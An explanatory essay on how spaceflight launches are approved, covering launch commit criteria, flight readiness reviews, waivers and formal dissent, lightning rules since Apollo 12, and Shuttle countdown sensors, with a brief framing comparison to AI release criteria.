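# Launch commit criteria, flight readiness reviews and waivers in spaceflight, and what they suggest for AI release criteria

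## How a launch is approved

A launch commit criterion is a condition, set by engineers in advance, that must be met before a rocket can lift off. Some criteria concern the weather, and others concern pressures, voltages and fluid levels in the rocket or at its launch pad. Many include a redline, which is a numerical limit on a measurement. Crossing it stops the countdown or shuts down an engine. NASA also holds a series of meetings at which every organisation responsible for part of the vehicle certifies that its part is ready. The main one is the flight readiness review, held some days or weeks before launch.

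Rockets sometimes fly with a limit unmet. This can be sensible if the limit was stricter than the evidence required, but it can also mean that the people in charge have got used to a warning. The signed approval looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how engineers arrived at the limit and who agreed to waive it. Companies that build AI systems now have a similar problem. They publish release criteria, which are conditions for deploying a new model, and have rewritten some of them under pressure.

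### What a criterion contains

Launch teams for NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, worked from *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, a rulebook whose entries share one layout. A typical entry covers the nitrogen purge of the orbiter's aft compartment, which keeps hazardous gases from building up there while crews fill the external tank. It gives the minimum and maximum readings for two pressure sensors, 44 and 86 inches of water for one and 66 and 98 for the other. The limits apply from T-6 hours (six hours before liftoff on the countdown clock, when tanking starts) to T-31 seconds. The entry also has a space for a preplanned contingency procedure, which is blank in this case.

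The derivation of the redline comes next. NASA calculated the minimum pressures from the flow required in a worst-case leak, about 75 pounds of nitrogen a minute. The normal flow is 110 pounds. The 86-inch maximum is the pressure at which NASA had certified the purge duct, plus losses along the line. The consequences of crossing the limit and the likely causes follow. With this record, an engineer who wants to change the limit 44 years later can look up what it protects.

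To check the surface wind limit, the launch weather officer uses readings from sensors beside the pad. During a planned pause with the clock at T-9 minutes, the officer forecasts the wind through to liftoff. Suppose the forecast is 26 knots from a bearing of 50 degrees, roughly north-east. The maximum for bearings from 0 to 62 degrees is 23 knots, so the launch is "No Go" and the clock stays at T-9 minutes. If the wind shifts to due east, where the maximum is 34 knots, the count can resume. If it doesn't shift before the day's launch window closes, the launch director scrubs, or calls off the attempt for the day. The officer can revise the forecast until T-5 minutes, and the same limits apply.

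NASA set the wind limits in the table by calculating separate limits for different pieces of hardware and using the lowest for each wind direction. In a north-easterly wind of 34 knots, the solid rocket boosters would have an adequate margin against buckling as the vehicle sways at engine ignition. The limit for that direction is 23 knots, however, because in a stronger wind the vent arm that swings away from the external tank could hit the structure and throw debris. In a southerly wind the booster casing is the weaker part, so the limit is 24 knots.

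Under the weather chapter of NASA's rulebook, which incorporates the surface wind table by reference, the weather constraints "shall not be waived". The launch director had discretion only to be stricter, and could hold for unstable weather even when every criterion was satisfied.

Some launch criteria specify how a violation can be cleared. The Shuttle could not launch if the air at the pad had stayed below a minimum temperature, which depended on wind and humidity, for more than 30 consecutive minutes. If that happened, the team kept a running heat balance. In five-minute steps, they subtracted the heat lost while the air was too cold, giving more weight to cold in a strong wind, and added the heat regained once the air was back above the limit, plus a minimal allowance for daylight. The violation cleared when the total turned positive. Nobody had to grant an exception, because engineers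 had set the terms of recovery before any launch was at stake. The rules for Artemis II, which launched four astronauts towards the Moon on 1 April 2026, still used a 30-minute window. According to *Meteorological criteria for the transfer and launch of the Artemis II mission*, the team could not launch if the temperature at two heights on the pad exceeded 94.5 degrees Fahrenheit for 30 consecutive minutes.

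### From the contractor to the final poll

These criteria govern the last hours before launch. The flight readiness review determines whether a vehicle is fit to be on the pad at all. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the loss of the orbiter and its crew in January 1986, described how the Shuttle's review moved up through four levels.

At Level IV, the lowest level, contractors certified in writing that the hardware they were responsible for was ready to fly. Their certificates went to Level III, the NASA project managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Marshall also held a presentation for its own director, and the director of the Kennedy Space Center in Florida chaired a review of the launch site's equipment. At Level II, each part of the Shuttle programme confirmed to the programme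 manager that it had finished manufacture, assembly, test and checkout. The Level I review came about two weeks before launch. NASA's associate administrator for space flight chaired it, and the chief engineer, the programme manager, the centre directors and senior contractor staff took part.

The notice for that review also set up a Mission Management Team, which took over responsibility for the vehicle's readiness 48 hours before launch and kept it until after landing. One day before launch, the team met to close any open work, review new or continuing anomalies, and hear the weather forecast for the launch site and emergency landing sites around the world.

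On 13 December 1985, NASA scheduled the Level I review for Challenger's last flight, and it held the review on 15 January 1986. The day-before meeting followed on 25 January. On 27 January the management team scrubbed the launch because of high crosswinds at the launch site, then asked everyone concerned whether a launch within 24 hours was feasible. All the meetings took place as the procedure required. The commission still judged the decision flawed because Level I could consider only what the lower levels reported to it, and the engineers' worries about the booster seals had not reached the top two levels.

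Until T-31 seconds in the countdown, members of the Shuttle launch team could ask the NASA test director for a hold. NASA listed seven points, from T-9 minutes onward, at which the clock could stop. After the last of these, a hold was impossible, and pressing a hold switch triggered a cutoff instead.

NASA runs a shorter sequence when it buys a launch from a commercial provider. *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005, revalidated April 2025) gives the schedule. A launch vehicle review takes place 30 to 60 days before launch, the flight readiness review 3 to 12 days before, and a launch readiness review no later than the day before. The launch readiness review ends with the responsible people signing a certificate of flight readiness. They include the launch contractor, a launch range official, and engineering and safety authorities independent of the project. About five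 minutes before liftoff, the NASA launch manager conducts the final poll and needs a "Go" from every party. Once the terminal count has started, nobody can waive a mandatory launch constraint, which keeps people from making that decision when they have little time to think and a strong reason to approve the launch.

Artemis II, a crewed mission, went through this process in the spring of 2026. The readiness review took two days and ended on 12 March, Wattles reported for CNN. The astronauts joined remotely, and every team reported "go" in a formal poll, according to Dicht in *Artemis II Passes Flight Readiness Review*. But NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) made the 1 April attempt subject to the "close out of remaining open work". A "go" at this stage is permission to continue preparing. Associate administrator Amit Kshatriya declared the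 mission go for launch only after the Mission Management Team met again just before the countdown began, as *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* recounts. The launch director still had to decide on launch day whether the weather was acceptable, based on the forecasters' report.

The poll did not certify that the risk was below an agreed figure, and John Honeycutt, who chaired the management team, gave reporters no specific estimate. Paul Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, told Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that the agency weighs the dangers and decides how far to reduce each one, rather than sorting missions into safe and unsafe. Hill attended a readiness review for Orion, the crew capsule, and was impressed, but he was not a detached observer because he had led the independent review of the capsule's heat shield.

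### Relief, and the right to object

By default, a NASA project must comply with every higher-level requirement unless someone formally grants relief. In its requirements for managing space flight programmes, which took effect in December 2024 for a stated term of one year, NASA (2024) distinguishes two kinds of relief by their timing. A deviation releases a project from a requirement before that requirement comes under configuration control, after which changes to it need formal approval. A waiver releases the project once the requirement is under that control. A programme that has flown for years under settled limits therefore mostly needs waivers.

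Either request must include a rationale, an evaluation of the risk and references to supporting material. The organisation that set the requirement decides, unless NASA has formally delegated that power, and it must get the agreement of others with a substantive interest. The people making the request must also tell the next level of management, and the project keeps approved requests in its records. When staff want a waiver from one of NASA's own directives, they use a form on which they must also state how long the exemption should last and what cost or schedule considerations lie behind it.

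The 2024 glossary has no entry for three other terms that matter just as much in practice. An in-flight anomaly is a formally logged departure from expected behaviour during a mission, which engineers must deal with before the next flight. A launch constraint is an open problem that by rule blocks launch until someone resolves it or managers accept a reason to fly. NASA also uses "constraint" more loosely, for things such as bad weather. The flight rationale is the written argument that it is acceptable to fly with a known problem.

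Engineers who think a rationale is wrong can lodge a formal dissent. NASA gives team members three choices about any decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and dissent formally. A dissent is for a disagreement important enough to need a timely decision from higher management, and it must reach at least two levels above the original decision. If there is time, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. Otherwise, they can present the case orally and do the paperwork afterwards. Management gives the dissenter a written answer, which goes into the project record. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the NASA administrator.

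The formal dissent process sets a high bar, as it did under its earlier name. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides from when the 2007 rules applied, describes a dissent as "a big deal" and contrasts it with milder remarks such as "I can live with it". The high bar keeps managers from being overwhelmed by appeals. But only a formal dissent has to go on record, so an engineer who disagrees and goes along may leave no record of the disagreement. KWBU (2026) reported that leaders and crew agreed unanimously to proceed with Artemis II, but under NASA's rules a unanimous poll can include people who would have decided otherwise.

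### Four ways past a limit

If the purge pressure in a Shuttle's aft compartment reads 43 inches of water during the countdown, below the minimum of 44, the launch can still go ahead in four ways.

1. Fix the fault. Technicians find the leak and repair it, and the pressure returns to its usual 69 inches or so.
2. Change the limit. Engineers show that 42 inches still delivers the 75 pounds of nitrogen a minute behind the original figure, and they rewrite the entry for this flight and later ones.
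3. Waive the limit once. The minimum stays at 44, and someone with the authority signs a permission for this launch alone.
4. Reinterpret the observation. The team concludes that the sensor is reading low, or that this sort of drop is not what the limit was meant to catch. The minimum stays at 44 and, on this reading, nobody has broken it.

Fixing the fault doesn't require changing the limit, but it can be slow. Before the Artemis II review, the rocket had to return to its assembly building because of a blocked helium flow. Engineers removed the connector between the upper stage and the ground equipment, reproduced the conditions in a test set-up and found that a seal could come loose under high pressure. Dicht reported that they removed that seal and redesigned another to do its job. They then tested and certified the new arrangement before reinstalling it. Such a repair changes the vehicle,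 so it needs its own supporting evidence.

A single decision to change the limit applies to every later flight. The change is also documented. Each page of the Shuttle rulebook lists a change number and the range of missions it applies to, and when NASA dropped a criterion, its number stayed in the index with the words "requirement deleted". A reviewer can compare the new limit with the reasoning used to derive the old one and see whether anyone addressed that reasoning.

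A waiver leaves the original limit in place, so the next flight will need another waiver if the problem persists. Repeated waivers are therefore easy to count, but someone senior has to keep the count, because each waiver can look minor on its own.

Reinterpretation is the hardest to judge from outside, partly because sensors do fail and it is often correct. NASA chose the purge redlines so that in a real fault the sensor in the duct would cross its limit before the sensor at the orbiter. A low reading at the orbiter alone therefore points to a bad instrument, and engineers had worked that out before any countdown. A convenient explanation is harder to trust when a team arrives at it only after seeing the reading.

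In NASA's 2024 requirements, the closest formal equivalent to reinterpreting a limit is a ruling that a requirement is "non-applicable". NASA intends this for cases where relief is obviously needed and anyone would probably agree, such as excusing a robotic spacecraft from the paperwork for carrying people. The project's own technical authority can approve some of these rulings without a separate waiver. An informal reinterpretation leaves even less of a record. If the team decides that the limit does not cover what it has seen, it does not request relief, so nobody has to write a risk evaluation or tell the next level of management.

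## Lightning rules from Apollo 12 to today

NASA and the US Air Force have tightened their lightning rules after accidents and relaxed them after research flights. In 1987 a weather team lacked the data to apply one of the rules and took that as permission to launch, without changing the rule or asking for a waiver.

### How a rocket triggers lightning

A thundercloud produces lightning when its electric field becomes strong enough to break down the air. Many charged clouds never reach that strength. A rocket climbing through one of them forms a long conductor together with its exhaust, which is hot enough to conduct electricity. Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, explain that this compresses the field around the vehicle and can strengthen it more than a hundredfold. If the field near the rocket reaches breakdown strength, lightning starts in a cloud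 that would not otherwise have produced any. Walterscheid (2008) traces the discharge to a positive leader, a positively charged channel of ionised air that keeps lengthening once it has formed.

Even a fairly weak electric field can endanger a rocket. *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Willett, Merceret and colleagues, 2016) gives a danger threshold of 3,000 volts per metre for a large booster at an altitude of 10 kilometres. In fine weather, the field near the ground is a few hundred volts per metre.

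Clouds become charged mainly where ice particles collide alongside water that is still liquid below freezing, between about 0 and −20 °C, so many of the rules depend on a cloud's temperature. Weather teams can also measure the electric field at the surface with instruments called field mills, but these can miss a charged cloud. In a long-lived cloud layer, opposite charge collects at the edges and masks the field inside.

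Launch records fit this account. In figures from before 1998 that Roeder and McNamara cite, Vandenberg in California lost 5.4 percent of its launch attempts to these rules, and Florida lost 4.7 percent. Yet Florida's launch sites are near the US maximum for thunderstorms, and Vandenberg is near the minimum. If natural lightning were the main problem, Vandenberg would have lost few attempts.

### Apollo 12

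Before Apollo 12, the only lightning rule was not to fly through a thunderstorm or a cumulonimbus, the tall cloud that produces thunderstorms. On 14 November 1969 a cold front was crossing central Florida, and the Apollo history's chapter *A Slower Pace* describes a broad band of cloud and rain with many thunderstorms.

*Moonport* (Benson and Faherty, 1978) lists the information Walter Kapryan, the launch operations director, had about the weather. An Air Force plane reported mild turbulence and no sign of lightning within 32 kilometres of the pad. Air Force One had just brought the president through the front without turbulence, and two astronauts called the weather satisfactory. Kapryan was also under pressure to decide, because a pump that topped up the liquid oxygen had failed with 82 minutes left on the countdown clock. Only the backup pump remained, and he had to launch then or scrub.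 The rules allowed a launch, and Kapryan went ahead at 11:22 a.m.

Lightning struck Apollo 12 at 36.5 seconds after liftoff. All three fuel cells, which powered the spacecraft, disconnected from its main circuits. Kranz and Covington's *Flight Control in the Apollo Program* recounts that the main electrical loads fell on two of the three batteries meant for re-entry. A second strike followed at 52 seconds, according to Live Science's *Lightning Strikes Almost Killed the Apollo 12 Mission*. The crew and flight controllers recovered the systems and completed the mission.

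Investigators concluded that the vehicle had probably triggered the lightning from a cloud that could not have produced it alone. *Moonport* reports that they opposed modifying the spacecraft and recommended stricter launch rules instead. From Apollo 13 onward, NASA would not launch within 8 kilometres of a thunderstorm, through the clouds of a cold front or squall line, or through cumulus (heaped) clouds with tops at 3,050 metres or higher. Kapryan had complied with the old rule, but it covered the wrong set of clouds, so better compliance would not have helped.

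A weaker warning came in 1976, when an Atlas rocket may have triggered a lightning strike. Its telemetry degraded for about 30 seconds, but the mission succeeded. Roeder and McNamara report that apparently nobody investigated it in depth as triggered lightning, and the rules did not change.

### Atlas-Centaur 67

On 26 March 1987 NASA launched an Atlas-Centaur carrying a naval communications satellite into thick cloud and heavy rain. About 48 seconds into the flight, a microphone in the nose cone recorded a loud noise and the battery voltages fluctuated. The first-stage engines then swung to one side as far as they could go, and the rocket tumbled. UPI (1987) reported that all data stopped at 52 seconds. Range safety staff sent a destruct command as the vehicle broke up, to keep the debris away from populated areas.

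Recovery teams found the steering computer in the sea. NASA's investigation board established that the rocket had triggered a cloud-to-ground lightning flash. *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* explains that the current induced a brief false signal in the computer's wiring, which caused the computer to issue a wrong steering command.

The launch team initially appeared to have followed the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket* reported that Busse, who led the review board, told reporters before its first full meeting that the team had violated no launch restriction. One restriction forbade liftoff with lightning within five miles of the pad, and the nearest recorded strike, 16 minutes before launch, was 17.8 miles away.

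But another rule restricted flight through thick cloud. To apply it, the weather team needed to know how thick and how cold the cloud was along the flight path, but it lacked the radar data and aircraft reports to determine this. It estimated both from balloon data, using several risky assumptions. The estimates didn't show that the rocket would break the rule, so the team cleared the launch. Willett and colleagues call this approach "Prove It's Dangerous". Under the opposite approach, "Prove It's Safe", the missing data would have stopped the countdown.

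The team also had readings from field mills near the pad, but the limit on such readings applied only to the Shuttle. Willett and colleagues think the readings alone should have kept the team from approving the weather.

They conclude that the existing rules, which they call very deficient, would still have prevented the launch if the team had evaluated them rigorously. They blame poor evaluation and training more than the rules. Scientists who write rules for other people to apply might be expected to say this, but their main point is hard to dispute. The team lacked the measurements a rule required, so it could not have known whether it was complying. In effect, the team had reinterpreted the rule, so nobody had to request a waiver.

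### The current rules

After the accident, several committees produced competing recommendations. The Air Force and NASA set up a group of outside scientists, now called the Lightning Advisory Panel, to advise on these recommendations, and heavily revised the rules in 1988. The main limits in the version NASA uses today (NASA, 2023) are listed below, with distances in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

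| Hazard | Basic limit |
|---|---|
| Lightning | Wait 30 minutes after any flash within 10 miles of the flight path, or from a thunderstorm within that distance |
| Cumulus cloud | Do not fly through one whose top is at −5 °C or colder, within 5 miles of one at −10 °C or colder, or within 10 miles of one at −20 °C or colder |
| Anvil cloud still attached to its storm | Stay more than 3 miles away. Between 3 and 5 miles, wait 3 hours after lightning; between 5 and 10 miles, wait 30 minutes |
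| Detached anvil cloud | Before flying through it, wait 4 hours after its last lightning and 3 hours after it separated from the storm |
| Debris cloud left by a decaying storm | Wait 3 hours before flying through it or within 3 miles |
| Thick cloud layer | Do not fly through a layer at least 4,500 feet thick with any part between 0 and −20 °C |
| Clouds of a front or similar disturbance | Do not fly through them if their tops are colder than 0 °C and there is moderate rain or melting precipitation within 5 miles |
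| Electric field at the ground | Wait 15 minutes after any reading of 1,000 volts per metre or more within 5 miles |

Most of these limits have exceptions. For example, a team may disregard a ground reading between 1,000 and 1,500 volts per metre if the only clouds within 10 miles are transparent, or are warm and have not recently been storm clouds. Since 2023 it may also disregard a higher reading, only if it comes from a single field mill, the sky has been clear or transparent for 15 minutes, and at least two working mills nearby read below 1,000. This second exception lets the team decide that an instrument is wrong, using conditions set before anyone sees the reading.

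Other provisions directly address what happened in 1987. The operator must have "clear and convincing evidence" that the weather violates none of the criteria. If it is unclear which of several rules covers a cloud, the team must apply them all. An operator who uses an instrument to qualify for an exception may not switch it off when its readings become unfavorable. If one accepted method detects rain, the team can't use another method to argue that there isn't any.

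The list also has a catch-all, which Willett and colleagues call the "Good Sense Rule". If the weather team sees a lightning hazard that no criterion covers, it must tell the official with final authority over the launch, who must not launch if the hazard is real. Volcanic plumes are one example, because scientists understand their electrification too poorly to set a numerical limit, but a prudent operator would still avoid flying through one.

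Suppose a launch window runs from 2:00 to 3:00 p.m., and a summer thunderstorm is 8 miles from the flight path. Its last flash was at 1:40, so the lightning rule blocks a launch until 2:10. At 2:10 the storm's top is still at −25 °C, and the cumulus rule forbids a launch within 10 miles of such a cloud, no matter how long ago it last produced lightning. By 2:20 the top has sunk to the −15 °C level, and the cumulus rule now allows a launch if the flight path is more than 5 miles from the cloud.

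At 2:22 a field mill near the pad briefly reads 1,100 volts per metre. The remains of the storm are too near and too cold for the exception, so the team has to wait until 2:37. By then a separate layer of cloud has drifted overhead. Part of it is below freezing, its radar echo is too strong for an exemption, and nobody has measured its thickness, so the team must treat it as a violation until it knows otherwise. At 2:45 a reconnaissance aircraft finds the base at 14,000 feet and the top at 18,000, which makes the layer 4,000 feet thick, 500 feet under the limit. The rocket can now lift off at 2:50, but under the procedure Roeder and McNamara describe, the launch stays on hold if any member of the weather team has doubts.

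### Relaxing a limit by measuring

The advisory panel, made up of specialists in atmospheric electricity and related fields, drafts the operative wording of the rules and works with the forecasters who apply them. A NASA programme can adapt the rules only with formal approval from the agency's technical authority, and an operator who proposes an alternative must show that it is at least as safe. In the Shuttle years, NASA could not change the lightning section of its own rulebook without coordinating with the Air Force's range safety office. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies a version of the rules to the commercial launches it licenses, and its *Launch Safety* (2011) amended that version to account for new information.

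Between 1990 and 1992, NASA sponsored flights by an aircraft carrying field mills, which measured the electric field in and around clouds. Before then, a rocket could not pass through a cumulus cloud whose top reached the +5 °C level. Afterwards the limit moved to −5 °C, a height at which the researchers had found little electrification. The present rule adds that clouds whose tops are between those two levels must not be producing rain, and that nearby field mills must have shown a weak field for 15 minutes.

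NASA took a similar approach to high electric field readings at the ground. On some summer mornings, field mill readings exceeded the launch limit just after sunrise with no significant cloud in the area. Forecasters suspected that the effect was confined to a shallow layer of air and harmless to a rocket, but they had no measurements to prove it. In early summer 1996 it threatened to scrub a Shuttle launch. Roeder and McNamara recount that the field died away in time for the Shuttle to launch on schedule, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the forecasters' explanation. Later that summer NASA paid for balloon flights, which confirmed that the layer was shallow, and the rules allowed for the effect only after that. NASA later raised a hydrogen limit for its Artemis Moon rocket, also after tests.

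A second aircraft campaign, in 2000 and 2001, focused on the rules that caused the most violations and the most questions from launch customers. It first showed that the limit used to mark the edge of a cloud, a radar echo of 10 dBZ (a unit of echo strength), was too loose, because the aircraft found potentially dangerous electric fields where the echo was close to 5 dBZ. The Air Force and NASA lowered the limit to 0 dBZ in 2003, as soon as they had the result. The campaign also supported relaxing the rules for flight near and through anvil clouds, but the agencies did not do so until 2005, when the analysis was complete.

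The current version of that relaxation lets a rocket fly through an attached anvil cloud if the cloud near the flight path is entirely below freezing and its strongest radar echo is under 7.5 dBZ. The panel's nominal target was a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that the field would exceed the chosen threshold. For this exception, Willett and colleagues put the probability of a field strong enough to trigger lightning at less than 2.8 in 1,000, and "probably" less than 9 in 100,000. Only the second figure meets the target, so the exception depends on some expert judgement. The panel required the cloud to be below freezing as a further margin, because melting ice can generate charge by a process that the radar statistics do not capture.

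The exceptions also depend on other rules being followed. When the panel calculated the anvil statistics, it left out measurements taken close to active storm cores or recent lightning because it assumed other rules would keep rockets away from both. If an operator waived the cumulus rule for one launch, the evidence behind the anvil exception might no longer apply.

Some limits are supported by much less evidence. The 15-minute wait after a high field reading and the 5-mile radius around the flight path came from a 1988 committee report, which gave no specific reason for either number. Willett and colleagues call these "legacy" provisions. The panel's physical argument for the wait is that a storm's field can pass through zero while reversing direction, which takes about 15 minutes, but nobody has tested the number experimentally. The panel has repeatedly reviewed such limits and kept them.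 Unlike with the Shuttle's purge pressures, an engineer who wants to change one of these limits cannot check the original derivation and would have to gather new evidence.

Most of the supporting data also come from Florida. The panel warns that it cannot be as statistically confident in the limits elsewhere, because storms in other climates build up and lose charge at different rates.

### False alarms and the record since 1987

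A 1995 study that Roeder and McNamara cite found that the lightning rules had scrubbed nearly 5 percent of launches from Florida and delayed 35 percent. Each scrub cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million, depending on the rocket. McNamara, Roeder and Merceret (2010) thought the rules might still be the leading weather cause of delays and scrubs there, even after they had been relaxed.

Nobody knows how many of those launches would have been safe, because rockets aren't launched when the rules forbid it. Research flights give a partial answer. Roeder and McNamara estimated that the 2005 anvil rule would increase launch opportunities by an average of 30 percent when anvil clouds were present, which implies that the older rule had stopped a fair number of launches unnecessarily. They estimated the saving at $75,000 a year, equivalent to avoiding about one inexpensive scrub every two years.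 The exceptions have also made some of the rules very complicated, and the panel has to keep the original limits for launch sites that lack the instruments to use the exceptions.

NASA reported in 2023 that no rocket launched in the United States had intercepted or triggered lightning on ascent since Atlas-Centaur 67. This is good evidence that the rules are strict enough when teams apply them rigorously. It doesn't show which limits are stricter than necessary, because if a 1-mile margin were enough, a 10-mile margin would produce the same perfect record.

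Many of the false alarms arise because the rules use a cloud's type and temperature as a substitute for the electric field inside it. Roeder and McNamara describe a criterion that would have let launch teams disregard several of the cloud rules whenever direct measurements showed a safe field along the whole flight path. It was part of the rules in the mid-2000s, but Florida's launch teams could not use it because they had no suitable sensors. The 2023 standard does not include it.

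## Automatic countdown stops and the Shuttle fuel sensors

In 1987 the Atlas-Centaur weather team could clear a launch without the measurements its rule required, because people applied the rule by hand. In the last minutes before launch, computers check many of the other criteria and stop the countdown if a reading is out of limits, which makes it hard to skip a check under pressure. But people still choose the limits, and between 2005 and 2007 NASA changed its rule on the Shuttle's fuel sensors several times without knowing why the sensors kept failing.

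### The last nine minutes

The Shuttle countdown paused at T-9 minutes for a final round of approvals. According to NASA, the test director first confirmed that the launch team had reported no violations of the launch criteria. The engineering director and the chair of the Mission Management Team confirmed that they had no open issues. The launch director then polled the managers and gave permission to continue.

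From there a program called the ground launch sequencer ran the count. It sent commands to the vehicle and the pad in a fixed order and compared their measurements with preset limits. *STS-93 at Twenty Years* (Sloss, 2019) describes how the sequencer's operators activated limits for thousands of measurements at around T-2 hours. At T-31 seconds the sequencer handed control to the orbiter's computers but kept monitoring. At T-10 seconds it sent the command that allowed them to start the main engines. The engines started at T-6.6 seconds, and the solid rocket boosters, which could not be shut down once lit, ignited at zero.

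NASA's *Ground Launch Sequencer Description Documentation* lists when each criterion stopped applying, such as T-5 minutes or T-31 seconds. If a reading failed before T-31 seconds, the sequencer stopped the clock at a later hold point, where engineers could deal with the problem and resume the countdown. After T-31 seconds, a failed reading caused a "breakout", in which the sequencer stopped the onboard computers and put the vehicle in a safe state. The team then had to reset the countdown to T-20 minutes or earlier. An operator could produce the same result by pressing a cutoff button.

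The countdown for the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries Artemis crews towards the Moon, allows shorter pauses as liftoff approaches. In the Artemis II countdown (NASA, 2026), the team can pause at T-6 minutes for as long as the launch window allows, and for up to 3 minutes between then and T-1 minute 30 seconds. After a longer pause, or a stop later in the count, the clock goes back to T-10 minutes. The rocket's computer takes over at about T-30 seconds, and any stop from then on ends the attempt for the day.

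Suppose a reading stops the clock at T-2 minutes and engineers need 5 minutes to clear it. That exceeds the 3-minute allowance, so the earliest liftoff is 15 minutes after the stop. A rehearsal in February 2026 ended at T-5 minutes 15 seconds, when the sequencer detected a spike in leaking hydrogen, according to Astronomy's *Artemis 2 wet dress rehearsal* (2026).

### Five aborts after ignition

The Shuttle's main engines started a few seconds before the boosters, so the computers could check them while the vehicle was still on the pad. Five times, the computers found a problem and shut the engines down. The table follows NASA's *STS-41D and the First Space Shuttle Launch Pad Abort*, except for the information about the valve on 41-D, which comes from Time.

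| Mission | Abort | Fault | Launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-D | 26 June 1984, T-4 seconds | Engine 1 did not ignite (NASA), or the fuel valve on engine 3 opened late (Time) | 65 days later |
| 51-F | 12 July 1985, T-3 seconds | A coolant valve on engine 2 seemed slow to close, but a sensor was at fault | 17 days later |
| STS-55 | 22 March 1993, about T-3 seconds | A fragment of rubber made an oxygen valve leak, and engine 3 did not reach full power | 35 days later |
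| STS-51 | 12 August 1993, about T-3 seconds | A fuel-flow sensor on engine 2 failed | 31 days later |
| STS-68 | 18 August 1994, T-1.9 seconds | The oxidiser turbine on engine 3 gave too high a temperature reading | 43 days later |

By NASA's account, at least two of the five were false alarms. The 51-F case is disputed, because AmericaSpace's *I Didn't Touch a Thing* (2020) blames the valve itself. An automatic check also halted a test firing in 1988, before the first flight after Challenger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Faces More Delays as Valve Problem Halts Test*, engineers could not at first tell whether a valve had closed too slowly or a sensor had misreported its position. In both cases, the computer had to act on the reading before people could investigate it.

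Stopping a launch was also dangerous. After the 41-D abort, an invisible hydrogen fire broke out at the rear of the orbiter. The crew stayed aboard for a while, but if they had evacuated at once, they would have run through the flames.

When 51-F launched on 29 July 1985, it had a separate engine problem. Engine 1 shut down 5 minutes 43 seconds into the flight, and Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned. Wayne Hale, a senior Shuttle manager, later wrote in a memo published in *STS-122* (Bergin, 2007) that faulty redline sensors had shut down a perfectly good engine. A false alarm on the pad delayed the launch by 17 days, but one in flight could have ended the mission or killed the crew. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence to stop a countdown than to shut down an engine in flight.

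### STS-93: a false alarm and a missed fault

On 20 July 1999 Columbia was seconds from starting its engines when a gas detector showed 640 parts per million of hydrogen in the engine compartment. According to NASA, this was more than double the limit. Ozzie Fish, the engineer watching the detector, called for a stop, and Barbara Kennedy, the sequencer operator, pressed the cutoff button less than half a second before the first engine would have started.

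The reading was false. FlightGlobal reported that the true level was about 114 parts per million. Fish and Kennedy had no time to check, and they were right to stop, since starting the engines during a real leak could have made things worse. Their speed also shortened the delay. Sloss notes that Columbia was ready again in two days, whereas recovering from a shutdown after ignition would have taken weeks.

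Columbia launched on 23 July after a weather delay, this time with a real leak. *STS-93 at Twenty Years* (2019) reports that fuel had begun to escape before liftoff, but no check stopped the launch. The leak, in the cooling tubes of an engine nozzle, caused the engine to burn more oxygen than planned. Near the end of the climb, sensors detected that the oxygen was almost gone and shut the engines down a fraction of a second early. The crew reached orbit and completed the mission.

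NASA could have set tighter limits to catch more real faults, but it would then have had more false alarms. Measuring the same quantity with several sensors and combining their readings by vote can reduce both missed faults and false alarms. The sequencer might continue if two of four readings were good, so a single broken sensor could not stop the launch. But if three sensors shared a fault that made them read "good", the vote would hide a real problem.

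### Masking a measurement

The sequencer's operators could also tell it to ignore a reading. Kennedy told Sloss that they could "mask" a measurement that did not apply to a mission or was out of tolerance that day. If one of four sensors was known to be bad, they could set its vote to good or bad. When the sequencer needs two good readings out of four, setting a bad sensor's vote to "good" means that only one working sensor has to pass.

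The operators typed in the change but did not decide the policy. Kennedy said NASA had usually approved these configurations beforehand. NASA also kept engineers at the individual system consoles from changing the limits on most measurements the sequencer was monitoring. Ransom (2012) writes in *STS-114* that Shuttle management could override a launch criterion if it had a reasonable justification. However, nobody could waive the weather rules.

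Engineers faced two such questions on Artemis II's launch day. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) reports that a battery in the launch abort system, which pulls the capsule away from a failing rocket, seemed too warm. Engineers believed the instrument was wrong, and the launch went ahead. They were also unsure whether range staff could send a destruct command if the rocket went off course. They ran a test to confirm that this equipment worked before clearing the launch, rather than relying on a diagnosis.

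### Why the rule required four sensors

The Shuttle's computers normally shut the engines down when the vehicle reached its target speed, with some propellant to spare. If the hydrogen ran out first, oxygen would keep flowing and the engine pumps would speed up until they caught fire or exploded. Four sensors near the bottom of the hydrogen tank protected against this. Martinez and Welzyn explain in *Lessons Learned from the Space Shuttle Engine Cutoff System (ECO) Anomalies* that the system became active about 10 seconds before the planned shutdown. It then cut the engines if two of the four sensors read "dry". A similar set of oxygen sensors had shut down Columbia's engines on STS-93.

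Each sensor contained a platinum wire. *Shuttle Liquid Hydrogen (LH2) Engine Cut-Off (ECO) System Anomaly* (Stirling, 2008) gives the wire's resistance as about 140 ohms at ordinary temperatures and 5 ohms in liquid hydrogen. An electronics box in the orbiter passed a current through the wire and reported "dry" when the resistance was high. But if the circuit broke, the computers received no signal and treated this as "wet", so a broken circuit gave the same reading as a sensor in liquid hydrogen.

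The launch team checked for broken circuits by sending an extra voltage that should make a submerged sensor read "dry". A sensor that still read "wet" had failed. The engines were still protected if two sensors failed this way. If three failed, the one remaining sensor could not provide the two "dry" readings needed to shut the engines down.

NASA originally required three working sensors. Harwood (2005), in *Engine Cut-Off Sensor Background*, reports that NASA raised the number to four after the Challenger accident because a single fault in another electronics box could disable two of them, leaving a vehicle that had launched with three with only one. Engineers later rewired Discovery to remove this weakness, but the rule stayed at four.

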